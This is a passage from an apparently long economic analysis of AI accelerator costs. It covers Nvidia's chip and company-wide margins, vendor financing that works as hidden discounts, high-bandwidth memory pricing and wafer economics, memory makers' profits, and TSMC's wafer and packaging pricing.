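In this example, cost rises by a quarter and the margin drops by more than two points, but gross profit per system rises by 11%. If Nvidia raised the price by only the extra $6.40 of cost, to $106.40, the margin would fall to about 70% (own calculation, August and October 2026 inputs). The example assumes that the increase applies to every product and that the product mix stays the same, and neither assumption will be quite true.

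According to TrendForce, Fubon Research has estimated that Nvidia could keep a margin of 75–80% by raising system prices, even if Rubin's memory costs nearly twice as much as the previous generation's. Nvidia itself forecasts a lower margin, so either it has chosen to raise prices less than buyers would accept, or it expects costs to rise more than Fubon assumed.

### Why the chip earns more than the company

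Lower margins on gaming products explain only a little of the gap between the 82% gross margin on a B200 and the 75% that Nvidia earns as a whole. S&P Global (2026) puts the gaming margin at 58.5% for the quarter to July 2026. Edge Computing, the division that includes gaming, brought in $7.2 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue that quarter. If the whole division earned 58.5%, the data-centre business would have earned about 76% (own calculation). This is a rough estimate because Edge Computing also sells workstations and chips for cars, whose margins may be higher.

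Most of the gap arises within the data-centre business. Nvidia designs some of the other parts of a rack, including processors and networking chips, and can charge a sizeable markup on them. It buys others, such as ordinary memory and cooling equipment, and resells them as part of the system. These bought-in parts add more to Nvidia's revenue than to its profit.

Suppose Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 together with other parts that cost it $3,500 and sell for $5,000 (invented figures). Revenue is $40,000 and cost is $9,900, so the margin is 75%, down from 82% for the chip alone, although Nvidia makes $1,500 more. Blackwood makes a similar point about the small fall in the October margin, noting that Nvidia's racks combine components with different cost structures.

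The margin needed on the other parts to give the data-centre average of 76% depends on their share of revenue. At $35,000 each, 72 B200s would make up 84% of HSBC's $3 million rack, so the margin on everything else would have to be just under 50%. In Morgan Stanley's Rubin rack, the accelerators make up only 51% of the price, so the other parts would need a margin of about 70% (own calculation, 2024–2026 inputs). The company's margin can therefore be well below the chip's even if Rubin's other parts are profitable.

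An 82% margin also seems a little high as an average. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia spent about $40 billion on accelerator components in 2025, assuming its 77% share of the four-company total in the last quarter held all year. At an 82% margin, accelerators built from those components would have brought in about $220 billion, but Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, including networking, was $193.7 billion.

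Some of the components were still in stock at the end of the year. Nvidia's inventories grew by $11.3 billion. If accelerator components made up all of that growth, accelerator sales at an 82% margin would be about $157 billion, which leaves room for networking and other products, but inventories also contain other things. An average price nearer $30,000 than $35,000 would fit the accounts more easily (own calculation, 2025 inputs). It would also be unsurprising, since the largest customers buy hundreds of thousands of chips and can bargain.

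The chip-level margin is better for estimating how far the price of an accelerator could fall, while the company-wide margin applies to the whole bill for a rack. Applying the company's 75% to the chip would understate Nvidia's markup, putting the price at four times cost instead of about five.

### How much of the margin pays for research

Nvidia pays for research and overheads out of its gross profit, and people often defend its high margin as a reward for years of expensive research.

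In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, about 10% of its $72.1 billion gross profit, and another $1.4 billion on sales and administration. In the October quarter, its gross profit was $86.7 billion and its operating expenses were $9.2 billion, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion. Nvidia could have charged a third of the price for the same products and still covered its manufacturing costs, research and overheads, with a gross margin of about 24% (own calculation).

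Counting the earlier research behind today's chips does not greatly change how much Nvidia keeps. From early 2019 to July 2026 Nvidia spent about $73 billion on research, less than its gross profit in the October 2026 quarter. It also licensed technology from Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and has paid that company $15.9 billion. Including this payment brings the total to about $89 billion, roughly equal to that quarter's gross profit (own calculation from company accounts).

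Because research is risky, investors fund it only if they expect to get back more than they put in. Even a fivefold return on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 research spending would be $92 billion, a little over three months of gross profit at the October rate.

Nvidia can charge so much because research made its chips, networking and software hard to replace, but that does not mean it needs the margin to pay for the research. Research took 42% of gross profit in fiscal 2020. By fiscal 2026, research spending had grown about sixfold and gross profit more than twentyfold (own calculation).

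The supply shortage probably supports the margin too. Kress told analysts in August that customers' forecasts implied 100% growth in the following year, while supply would allow about 70%. A seller in that position has little reason to cut prices. The accounts can't show how much of the margin would remain if supply caught up.

### AMD's smaller margin

AMD is Nvidia's closest competitor in selling accelerators to outside customers and, like Nvidia, designs chips that TSMC makes. In its annual results, AMD reported a gross margin of 49% in 2024 and about 50% in 2025. Its revenue was therefore about twice its cost of sales, compared with about four times for Nvidia.

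The comparison is imperfect because AMD also sells large numbers of processors for personal computers and game consoles, but its finance chief, Jean Hu, has told analysts that its accelerators are less profitable than the company average. Restrictions on exports to China also led AMD to take a charge of about $800 million in 2025 for a chip made for that market.

AMD spends a much larger share of its gross profit on research than Nvidia does. In 2024 it spent $6.5 billion, about half of its gross profit. Nvidia spent twice as much in fiscal 2025, which covers nearly the same months, but that was only 13% of its gross profit.

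AMD's margin gives a rough idea of what a designer can charge without Nvidia's market position. If Nvidia sold a B200 that costs $6,400 to make at a 50% margin, the price would be $12,800, a little over a third of $35,000 (own calculation, 2025 inputs). This is not a forecast of how competition would affect Nvidia's prices, because AMD sets its prices in a market where Nvidia's are very high. Both companies might have to charge less if customers had more good alternatives.

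### Discounts that do not appear in the price

A seller can make its product cheaper without lowering the price, for instance by investing in the customer, guaranteeing its debts or waiting longer for payment. AMD did this with its own shares in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares for one cent each, in stages tied to purchases and to AMD's share price. At $200 a share, roughly the price after the announcement, the full grant would be worth $32 billion.

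Nvidia's arrangements are harder to value because it usually gets something in return. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Suppose a lab buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems and Nvidia pays $1 billion for shares in the lab. If the shares are worth $1 billion, Nvidia has exchanged cash for an asset of equal value and the systems still cost the lab $10 billion. If other investors would have paid only $700 million for the shares, the lab has received a $300 million discount, or 3% of the systems' price. Nvidia's reported gross margin could well be the same in both cases, because the value of a private company's shares is hard to prove.

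Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027. If all of this were counted as a discount to customers and subtracted from revenue, the gross margin would fall from 75% to 67% (own calculation). This is an upper limit, and the true effect must be much smaller, because Nvidia received shares for the money and recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the same six months. However, those gains depend partly on the labs' continued growth, and the labs need Nvidia's chips to grow.

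Guarantees can be worth a lot to a customer without costing the seller anything at first. OpenAI will rent the Ohio campus under 20-year leases, and Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If an outside guarantor charged 1% a year and the average exposure were half the maximum, the guarantee would cost about $10 billion over 20 years, or 5–7% of Nvidia's expected revenue from one generation of equipment there. At 3% a year, it would cost 16–21% of that revenue (own calculation with invented fees). The guarantee is in effect a discount, and it would be a smaller one on each generation if it were spread over several.

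Nvidia has a different arrangement for neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. It promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if no one else rents it, which helps the owner to borrow. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above a set level. The neocloud therefore pays Nvidia more than the purchase price of its chips if demand for AI stays strong, and gets some of the money back if demand collapses. Nvidia's commitments under these agreements came to $36 billion in July 2026.

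Longer payment terms matter much less. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45 the previous quarter. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra 15 days are worth about 0.2% of the price (own calculation).

Kress acknowledged on the August call that some people would call Nvidia's support for the labs circular financing, because the money can return to Nvidia as revenue. She answered that the labs are growing faster than their credit allows, and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to other customers if a lab failed. The redeployment argument is persuasive if one lab fails during a shortage, but less so if demand falls generally, because many customers might fail together and few others would want the machines.

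The shortage also makes it less obvious why Nvidia would offer discounts. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips, as Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out on the same call. Supporting selected customers could help Nvidia keep them without cutting prices for everyone else. Nvidia expects labs that rely on its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in the following year. Even a hidden 20% discount on all of those sales would lower its average price by 5% and cut its margin from 72.5% to about 71% (own calculation, August 2026 inputs).

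## Why does high-bandwidth memory cost so much?

Memory is the largest part of an accelerator's cost, and Nvidia blames memory prices for the lower margin it expects in 2027. HBM is expensive partly because it is hard to make. Its price also depends on how much memory makers could earn by using the same wafers for other products.

### How memory makers build a stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. An ordinary DRAM module has its chips side by side on a circuit board and sends data over 64 connections. An HBM4 stack has its chips on top of one another and uses 2,048 connections, so it can send data to a processor much faster.

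To make a stack, a memory maker produces DRAM dies with thousands of copper-filled holes running through the silicon. These holes, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power from one die to the next. The maker grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, cuts out the dies and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of one another. A base die underneath passes data between the stack and the processor.

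The base die has become a substantial cost. SK Hynix has TSMC make its HBM4 base dies, which Wang and Chen report added roughly 30% to production costs (*Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia, targets early 2026 shipments*). Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process.

Comparing stacks of different heights is another way to estimate what the base die costs. A stack of eight dies needs a whole base die but holds a third less memory than a stack of twelve. The market researcher TrendForce expects eight-die HBM4 to cost 5–10% more per gigabyte than twelve-die HBM4 (Xu, *Goldman memory expert call*). If the base die explains the whole difference, it accounts for 10–20% of the price of a twelve-die stack (own calculation, October 2026 inputs). A month earlier, TrendForce had estimated a premium of 10–20% (Park 2026, *Average HBM price to jump 121% next year*), which would double the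 base die's share.

### Why HBM uses three times as many wafers

The vias and the wide interface take up space on every die, so a wafer of HBM dies holds fewer gigabytes than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Stacking causes further losses, because one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. Even if each die in a twelve-die stack has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 89% of stacks will work. Wang and Chen report a yield of roughly 50% for Samsung's HBM4 in late 2025, before mass production.

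TrendForce estimates that, together, these factors make HBM require three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of conventional memory (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A Micron executive cited by S&P Global (2026) also put the ratio above three and said it rises with each generation.

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) implies a slightly lower ratio. It forecasts that HBM will take 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the memory, so each gigabyte of HBM uses about 2.9 times as many wafers as a gigabyte of other DRAM. The forecast for the end of 2027, 30% of wafers and 13% of memory, gives almost the same ratio (own calculation).

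### What the same wafer could earn elsewhere

Accelerator designers can buy HBM from only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia relied mostly on the first two until Micron began supplying it with HBM3E, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. All three also make ordinary DRAM and can switch wafers between it and HBM, so they have little reason to make more HBM unless they earn at least as much from an HBM wafer as from an ordinary DRAM wafer.

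TrendForce compares the two by estimating revenue per wafer from die size, yield and price:

revenue per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × gigabytes per die × price per gigabyte

Suppose an ordinary DRAM die measures 50 square millimetres and holds 2 gigabytes. A wafer fits about 1,265 of them, and at a 90% yield the working dies hold about 2,280 gigabytes. Suppose an HBM die measures 120 square millimetres and holds 3 gigabytes. A wafer fits about 506 of them, and if half end up in working stacks, those hold about 760 gigabytes, a third as much as the ordinary DRAM wafer. These die sizes and yields are illustrative, chosen to match the three-to-one ratio.

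The table combines them with reported prices. Prices here are per gigabyte, so they are eight times the per-gigabit prices that the memory industry usually quotes.

| Product | Price per gigabyte | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, 2025 | $2.90 | $6,600 |
| HBM in a B200, 2025 | $15.00 | $11,400 |
| Ordinary DRAM, 2026, as forecast in January | $6.30 | $14,400 |
| HBM, 2026 average | $13.40 | $10,100 |
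| HBM, 2027 average (forecast) | $29.60 | $22,500 |

The author calculated the revenue figures. The ordinary DRAM prices are Samsung's, from analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026), which the author assumes are per gigabit. The B200 price is Epoch AI's central estimate, and the two HBM averages are from TrendForce.

To earn the same revenue per wafer as ordinary DRAM, HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte, plus a little more to cover stacking and the base die. In 2025 an HBM wafer brought in much more revenue than an ordinary DRAM wafer. In 2026 it brought in less, because HBM sold for only twice as much per gigabyte.

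The January forecast was also too low. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts the price of HBM close to that of conventional DRAM. If both sold for $13.40 per gigabyte, a conventional DRAM wafer would bring in about $30,400, three times as much as an HBM wafer. HBM would have to sell for about $40 per gigabyte to match that revenue per wafer, well above TrendForce's forecast average for 2027 (own calculation, 2026 inputs).

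Nvidia therefore paid a high price for HBM in 2026 relative to its manufacturing cost, but a low one relative to what the memory makers could have earned by making other products instead.

### Why the price rise came late

Memory makers usually fix HBM prices for a year at a time, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025. Buyers then had more bargaining power than sellers, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). In September 2025, TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* still predicted a price war in HBM3E.

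Ordinary DRAM prices then surged in the second half of the year. By August 2026, some prices for DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, had nearly quadrupled in a year, and HBM prices did not keep up. TrendForce estimates that from the first quarter of 2026, HBM brought in less revenue per wafer and was less profitable than 64-gigabyte server modules.

Wang and Chen report that SK Hynix's price to Nvidia for HBM4 in 2026 was in the mid-$500s per stack, compared with the mid-$300s for a twelve-die stack of HBM3E. At 36 gigabytes per stack, those prices come to about $15 and $10 per gigabyte (own calculation). Samsung, which had previously undercut SK Hynix, asked for the same HBM4 price.

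The $10 price for HBM3E is well below the $14–17 that Epoch AI assumed for the B200. Both figures could be right if prices fell when the 2026 contracts took effect. The later increase of nearly 20% brings the $10 price to between $11 and $12, close to the BofA estimate of $11.26. The memory in a B200 may therefore have cost less in 2026 than Epoch AI's estimate.

By June 2026, negotiations for 2027 had stalled because suppliers wanted an HBM wafer to earn as much as an ordinary one, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). SK Hynix announced in late October that it had agreed prices and volumes with its main customers. The company's finance chief expected the profitability gap to narrow meaningfully, according to Park's *SK hynix completes talks on next year's HBM prices and volumes* (2026). He did not predict that it would close, which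 fits the calculation above.

### How much more HBM will cost in 2027

Forecasts of the 2027 price varied widely. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who said prices could more than double. In August, TrendForce reported one forecast of a rise of over 50% and another, from the bank UBS, of about 79%. In September, TrendForce's own forecast was a 121% rise in the average price, and in October and November it was 122%. Goldman Sachs expected the main suppliers to raise prices by 100–160%.

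The highest forecasts came closer to the contracts, so they probably reflect better information. In August, after talking to people in the industry, the investment bank Cantor reported that SK Hynix was charging Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, according to Park (2026), in *"HBM4 at a bargain price"? A US bank saw different SK hynix prices*. The figures appear to be for 2027 supplies. Nvidia's lower price makes sense, since TrendForce expects it to account for 42% of HBM demand that year, compared with 31% for Google.

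The table compares HBM4 prices for a 36-gigabyte stack and for the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU (own calculation from the prices per gigabyte or per stack).

| Estimate | Per gigabyte | Per stack | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, SK Hynix's reported price to Nvidia | $15 | $550 | $4,400 |
| 2026, TrendForce | At least $16.40 | At least $590 | At least $4,700 |
| 2026, BofA | $18.40 | $660 | $5,300 |
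| 2027, TrendForce | $24–44 | $860–1,580 | $6,900–12,700 |
| 2027, Cantor, price to Nvidia | $32 | $1,150 | $9,200 |
| 2027, Bernstein | $53 | $1,910 | $15,300 |

Cantor's $32 is a better central assumption for Rubin in 2027 because Bernstein's $53 is above the top of TrendForce's range and Nvidia seems to pay less than most buyers. However, Cantor's figure comes from conversations, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

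The shift from HBM3E to HBM4, which costs more to make, explains very little of the jump in the average price. TrendForce expects HBM4's share of shipments to rise from 31% to 51%, but at 2026 prices, that shift alone would raise the average by only about 7%. TrendForce also expects HBM4 to provide nearly 60% of HBM revenue in 2027, which implies that the average price of all other HBM will roughly double, from about $12 to $24 per gigabyte (own calculation, October and November 2026 inputs). Most of that other memory is HBM3E, which factories have been making for years. Some is HBM4E, a newer and more expensive product, so the price of HBM3E may rise somewhat less.

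TrendForce expects HBM revenue to grow by more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion. With prices up 122%, the amount of memory sold would grow by only about 50%. The same memory would cost about $90 billion at 2026 prices, so the price rise would add roughly $110 billion to buyers' bills (own calculation). Sean calls such an increase a transfer from chip buyers to the three memory makers.

### What the memory makers earn

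SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Revenue had grown by 328% in a year and operating profit by 632%, so the margin a year earlier was about 47% (own calculation). Operating margin deducts research and overheads as well as production costs, so the margin over production costs alone was higher than 80%.

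Micron's operating margin rose from 32.3% to 80.7% in the year to its June–August quarter, and its adjusted gross margin reached 87.0% (Park, 2026, *Micron's fourth-quarter revenue hits 73 trillion won*).

Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). That is a margin of 72%, but the division also includes a foundry business. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the revenue (Park, *Samsung's quarterly operating profit tops 100 trillion won*, 2026). If the rest of the division broke even, memory's operating margin was about 76% (own calculation).

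None of these is a margin on HBM. The companies also sell ordinary DRAM and flash storage, which brought in much of their profit in 2026. The 88% in Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* is for a business unrelated to accelerators. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that is not one of the three HBM suppliers, reached a gross margin of 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

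HBM probably earned far less. In August 2026 the Korean outlet Bloter, cited by TrendForce, put its profitability about 40 percentage points below that of DDR5. If DDR5 had a gross margin of 87%, HBM's would have been about 47%. At the 2026 average price of $13.40 per gigabyte, that implies a production cost of about $7. If the cost stayed the same while the price rose to $29.60, the margin would reach 76% in 2027 (own calculation). These estimates are rough because Bloter may have meant operating margins and the move to HBM4 will raise the average cost. But applying SK Hynix's 80% margin to the memory in a 2026 accelerator would clearly overstate the profit in the memory's price.

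Much of the profit seems to come from scarce supply. TrendForce expects little useful new DRAM capacity before 2028, because the memory makers lack clean-room space and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding the lines that make through-silicon vias, but only from 380,000 wafers a month to 540,000 by the end of 2027. Sean calculates that CoWoS-type packaging capacity will grow about twice as fast, so memory may limit accelerator production more than packaging does.

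Market power could still contribute. TrendForce notes that suppliers may adjust the pace of expansion to the demand they expect. Three companies can limit new factories more easily than a larger number could. CXMT's high margin does not show whether market power raises prices, because a smaller competitor would benefit from high prices whatever caused them.

### Contracts for 2027 and 2028

Large customers have responded to the shortage by making longer commitments. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nam describes these customers as cloud companies, while Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, calls them only major customers. The agreements include deposits, which customers risk losing if they buy less than they promised.

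Samsung has reportedly signed five-year contracts for all of its HBM and 70% of its general-purpose DRAM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*).

Micron has disclosed more of its terms. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had signed 16 agreements running from 2026 to 2030. Customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take them, and have put up $18 billion in deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Each contract has a minimum and a maximum price, with the maximum roughly equal to the market price of DRAM in the second quarter of 2026. The agreements cover memory in general, not just HBM, and some of the customers are car-parts suppliers. Micron has separately sold most of its HBM for 2027.

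Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. The new total is more than three times its record revenue for the quarter.

TrendForce estimates that long-term contracts cover 60–70% of DRAM supply and could slow price rises in 2027, although customers who want more than they ordered will have to pay higher prices. The quarterly forecasts for ordinary DRAM in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a price increase of 8–31% during 2027 (own calculation).

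The same contracts would slow a fall in HBM prices. Memory has a long history of gluts, and a buyer with a fixed annual price or a contractual minimum would keep paying it after the market price had dropped. Nvidia's HBM contracts protected it from the surge in DRAM prices in 2026. If DRAM prices collapsed in the middle of 2027, Nvidia could be paying more for HBM than memory makers could earn by using the same wafers for other products.

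## How much pricing power does TSMC have?

Designers of leading accelerators rely almost entirely on TSMC for processor dies and packaging, whereas the three makers of high-bandwidth memory compete with one another. Even so, TSMC seems to charge less than its market power would allow. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which is high for a manufacturer but below Nvidia's 74.8% and Micron's 87%.

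### Why designers stay with TSMC

Engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturing process. To move it to another foundry, they have to redo much of the layout, test the new version and wait while the foundry learns to make it at a good yield. That takes years, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out, and the new process may be worse. The possible saving is small, because the chip accounts for little of the full system's cost.

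Nvidia would risk far more than it could save by switching to a rival foundry. It earned about $6.7 billion of gross profit a week in the quarter to October 2026, while Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $7.0 billion on logic dies in all of 2025 (own calculation). Even a large discount from a rival might not compensate Nvidia for a product that arrived months late.

The main alternatives to TSMC are Samsung and Intel. Samsung already makes its own HBM4 base dies. Stratechery considers Intel close to TSMC technically, but Intel lacks large outside customers. A foundry improves by making chips for other companies, but those companies want to see the improvement before they commit.

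In June 2026, *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full* (Chen, 2026) relayed reports that Google could shift some TPU production to Intel and that Samsung could make some AMD products. These reports were market rumours, not announced orders.

Buyers have even less choice in packaging. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of an October call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he doubted any other company could. Wei has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's roughly 90% share of advanced packaging suggests that buyers agree.

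### From two times cost to three

The yearly margins below come from TSMC's annual results, and the 2026 figures from the October call. The markups are own calculations.

| Period | Gross margin | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50.1% | 2.0 times cost |
| 2017 | 50.6% | 2.0 |
| 2018 | 48.3% | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 46.0% | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 53.1% | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 51.6% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 54.4% | 2.2 |
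| 2024 | 56.1% | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 59.9% | 2.5 |
| 2026, second quarter | 67.7% | 3.1 |
| 2026, third quarter | 66.4% | 3.0 |

TSMC charges about 50% more per dollar of production cost than it did ten years ago, and most of that increase came after 2023. Its margin depends on its prices, but also on how full its plants are and on the exchange rate, because TSMC bills mostly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. For the last quarter of 2026, TSMC expects a margin of 65–67%.

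These are averages over everything TSMC makes, including phone processors and chips on much older processes. TSMC does not publish a margin for accelerators.

### What a wafer costs

TSMC names its processes in nanometres, and newer processes have smaller numbers. It keeps its prices secret, so figures come from analysts and people in the industry. Most of the figures below are from an interview published by In Practise, a research service for investors.

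| Process | Estimated price per wafer |
|---|---|
| 28 nm and older | Under $3,000 |
| 12–16 nm | About $4,000 |
| 7 nm | About $9,000 |
| 5 nm | About $17,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,000, before a rise of up to 10% in 2025 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 |

The 4-nanometre price is from a Morgan Stanley note reported by AleksandarK in *TSMC to Raise Wafer Prices by 10% in 2025, Customers Seemingly Agree*. The 3-nanometre price is Epoch AI's central estimate. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process, so the $17,000 per wafer that Epoch AI assumed for the B200 may be a little low. At $19,800 per wafer, the B200 would cost about $190 more to build (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

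### How much of the increase is cost

TSMC's average wafer price rose by 15.9% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Shilov, in *TSMC's average wafer prices increased by over 15% each year since 2019*, reports. Over six years that multiplies the price by 2.4. Combining this with TSMC's gross margins gives a rough split between cost and profit. Take an average wafer that sold for $100 in 2019:

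| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $242 |
| Production cost | $54 | $97 |
| Gross profit | $46 | $145 |

Production cost rose by 80%, but if TSMC had kept its 2019 margin, the 2025 wafer would have sold for about $180 instead of $242 (own calculation). This calculation applies company-wide margins to wafers alone, and 2019 was the low point for the margin. At a 50% margin, which was more typical of the years before, the price would have been about $194.

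Much of the rise in the average also came from customers buying newer kinds of wafer, so a 7-nanometre wafer did not necessarily sell for 2.4 times as much in 2025 as in 2019.

According to Shilov's headline, the gross profit on a wafer rose 3.3-fold in 2025 alone. That can't be right, because TSMC's company-wide margin rose by less than four percentage points that year. The figure does fit the whole period since 2019, when the increase was 3.2-fold according to the table.

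TSMC's costs are still rising. Park (2026), in *TSMC to raise chip production prices by up to 10% next year*, cites more expensive materials and machinery, and new plants in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden. On the October call, finance chief Wendell Huang said that starting mass production at 2 nanometres was the main reason the margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter. He said overseas plants would take nearly two points off the 2026 margin, and three to four points in the next several years.

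Extra overseas costs equal to 1–2% of TSMC's revenue would justify only a small price rise. TSMC would have to raise all its prices by about 3–6% to keep its margin at 66.4%, or by only 1–2% to keep the same profit in dollars (own calculation, October 2026 inputs).

### How the accounts treat a chip plant

Most of the cost of a wafer is money TSMC spent years earlier on the plant and its machines. Accountants spread that spending over the machines' assumed working life and count part of it each year as depreciation. TSMC depreciates its machinery over five years at most. Its depreciation in 2024 equaled about half of its cost of revenue (own calculation from its annual accounts).

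Suppose a production line has $5 billion of machines and can make 240,000 wafers a year (invented figures). If the machines are depreciated evenly over five years, depreciation is $1 billion a year, or about $4,200 per wafer when the line is full. If orders halve, depreciation per wafer rises to about $8,300. In the sixth year it falls to zero, even if the line runs as before.

Depreciation makes a process look more expensive when it is new than when it is old. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, so it has probably written off some of the machines that make Blackwell's dies. The margin on those wafers can rise even if their price stays the same.

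TSMC's 5-nanometre machines can still be worth a lot after their book value falls to zero. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre wafers, so any machine it keeps for Blackwell can't be used to help make Rubin.

Depreciation also explains some of the high margin. As Stratechery notes, a foundry's costs hardly fall when demand does, so profits in good years have to make up for possible losses in bad ones. TechInsights' *TSMC's 60% Margin Quest* makes the stronger claim that TSMC needs a 60% gross margin to pay for the plants that keep it at the leading edge.

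The third quarter of 2026 does not support that. TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent NT$443 billion on plants and equipment. A gross margin just over 50% would have covered that spending, and about 57% would have covered the quarter's dividend as well (own calculation, before any change in tax). But the quarter was exceptionally good, and a foundry that planned for 50% margins would have little protection in a slump.

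### Packaging

CoWoS capacity was 13,000 wafers a month in 2023, and TSMC aimed for 75,000 by late 2025, according to the blogger nikhs in *TSMC 3Q25 Earnings*. Demand still exceeded supply. In *AI hands foundries pricing power* (June 2026), Chen expected the shortage to last a long time.

The number of finished accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers because the packages are getting larger. A wafer holds about 16 B200 packages, or about 12 packages that are five times the exposure limit. TSMC is developing packages of nine and 14 times the limit, and a wafer would hold only two or three of the largest (own calculation).

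Package size also affects the estimated price per accelerator, because analysts usually estimate CoWoS prices per wafer and fewer large packages fit on each one. At Epoch AI's estimate of $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, packaging costs about $1,060 per accelerator when 16 fit on a wafer, $1,420 when 12 fit and at least $5,700 when three fit, before counting failures (own calculation, 2025 inputs). TSMC hopes to limit the increase with CoPoS, a process that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel to waste less space at the edges.

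TSMC does not report a separate margin for packaging. Its managers told investors in 2024 that the margin had been well below the company average and was getting closer to it. Readers can't tell from the published accounts whether it has caught up. If packaging brought in 10% of revenue at a 50% margin, the rest of the business would have needed a 68.2% margin to produce the reported company-wide margin of 66.4%, a difference too small to notice (own calculation with invented packaging figures).

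### What a 10% price rise does to a B200

In June 2026, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise prices by 5–10% on processes that made up 74% of its wafer business. In July, Park cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that prices would rise by up to 10% from 2027, including on older processes. Customers who want more high-performance capacity than they first ordered would pay a further 10–15%, according to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026).

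TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* reports that by November, chip designers in Taiwan were hearing of increases between 10% and more than 20%. Those figures cover several foundries, and TrendForce expects the sharpest rises on 8-inch wafers, which are smaller and older than the 12-inch wafers used for accelerators. For an Nvidia order, 5–10% is therefore still the better estimate.

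The table applies several increases to a B200 that costs $6,400 to build and sells for $35,000. It includes the dies lost in failed packages (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

| Change | Extra cost per B200 | Nvidia's margin if the price stays at $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7% |
| Wafers 10% dearer | $120 | 81.4% |
| Wafers and packaging 10% dearer | $230 | 81.1% |
| Wafers 25% dearer | $290 | 80.9% |
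| Wafers twice the price | $1,160 | 78.4% |
| Wafers three times the price | $2,310 | 75.1% |

A 10% rise in wafer prices would raise the price of the accelerator by a third of 1% if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, or by about $630 (1.8%) if it also applied its usual markup to that cost.

The dies from one Blackwell wafer go into about 15 working accelerators, which sell for roughly $510,000 in total. TSMC gets $17,000 for the wafer and about $16,000 for packaging those accelerators (own calculation, same inputs).

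### Why TSMC does not charge more

Nvidia could clearly pay much more, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested as much. In 2024, Wei recalled complaining to Huang about how expensive Nvidia's products were and said he was thinking of showing TSMC's value too, according to PC Gamer's *TSMC's chairman hints at potential higher prices for Nvidia*. Huang replied that a price rise would be consistent with the value TSMC delivers. This was easy for him to say because higher wafer prices would hurt AMD, whose margin is about 50%, more than they would hurt Nvidia.

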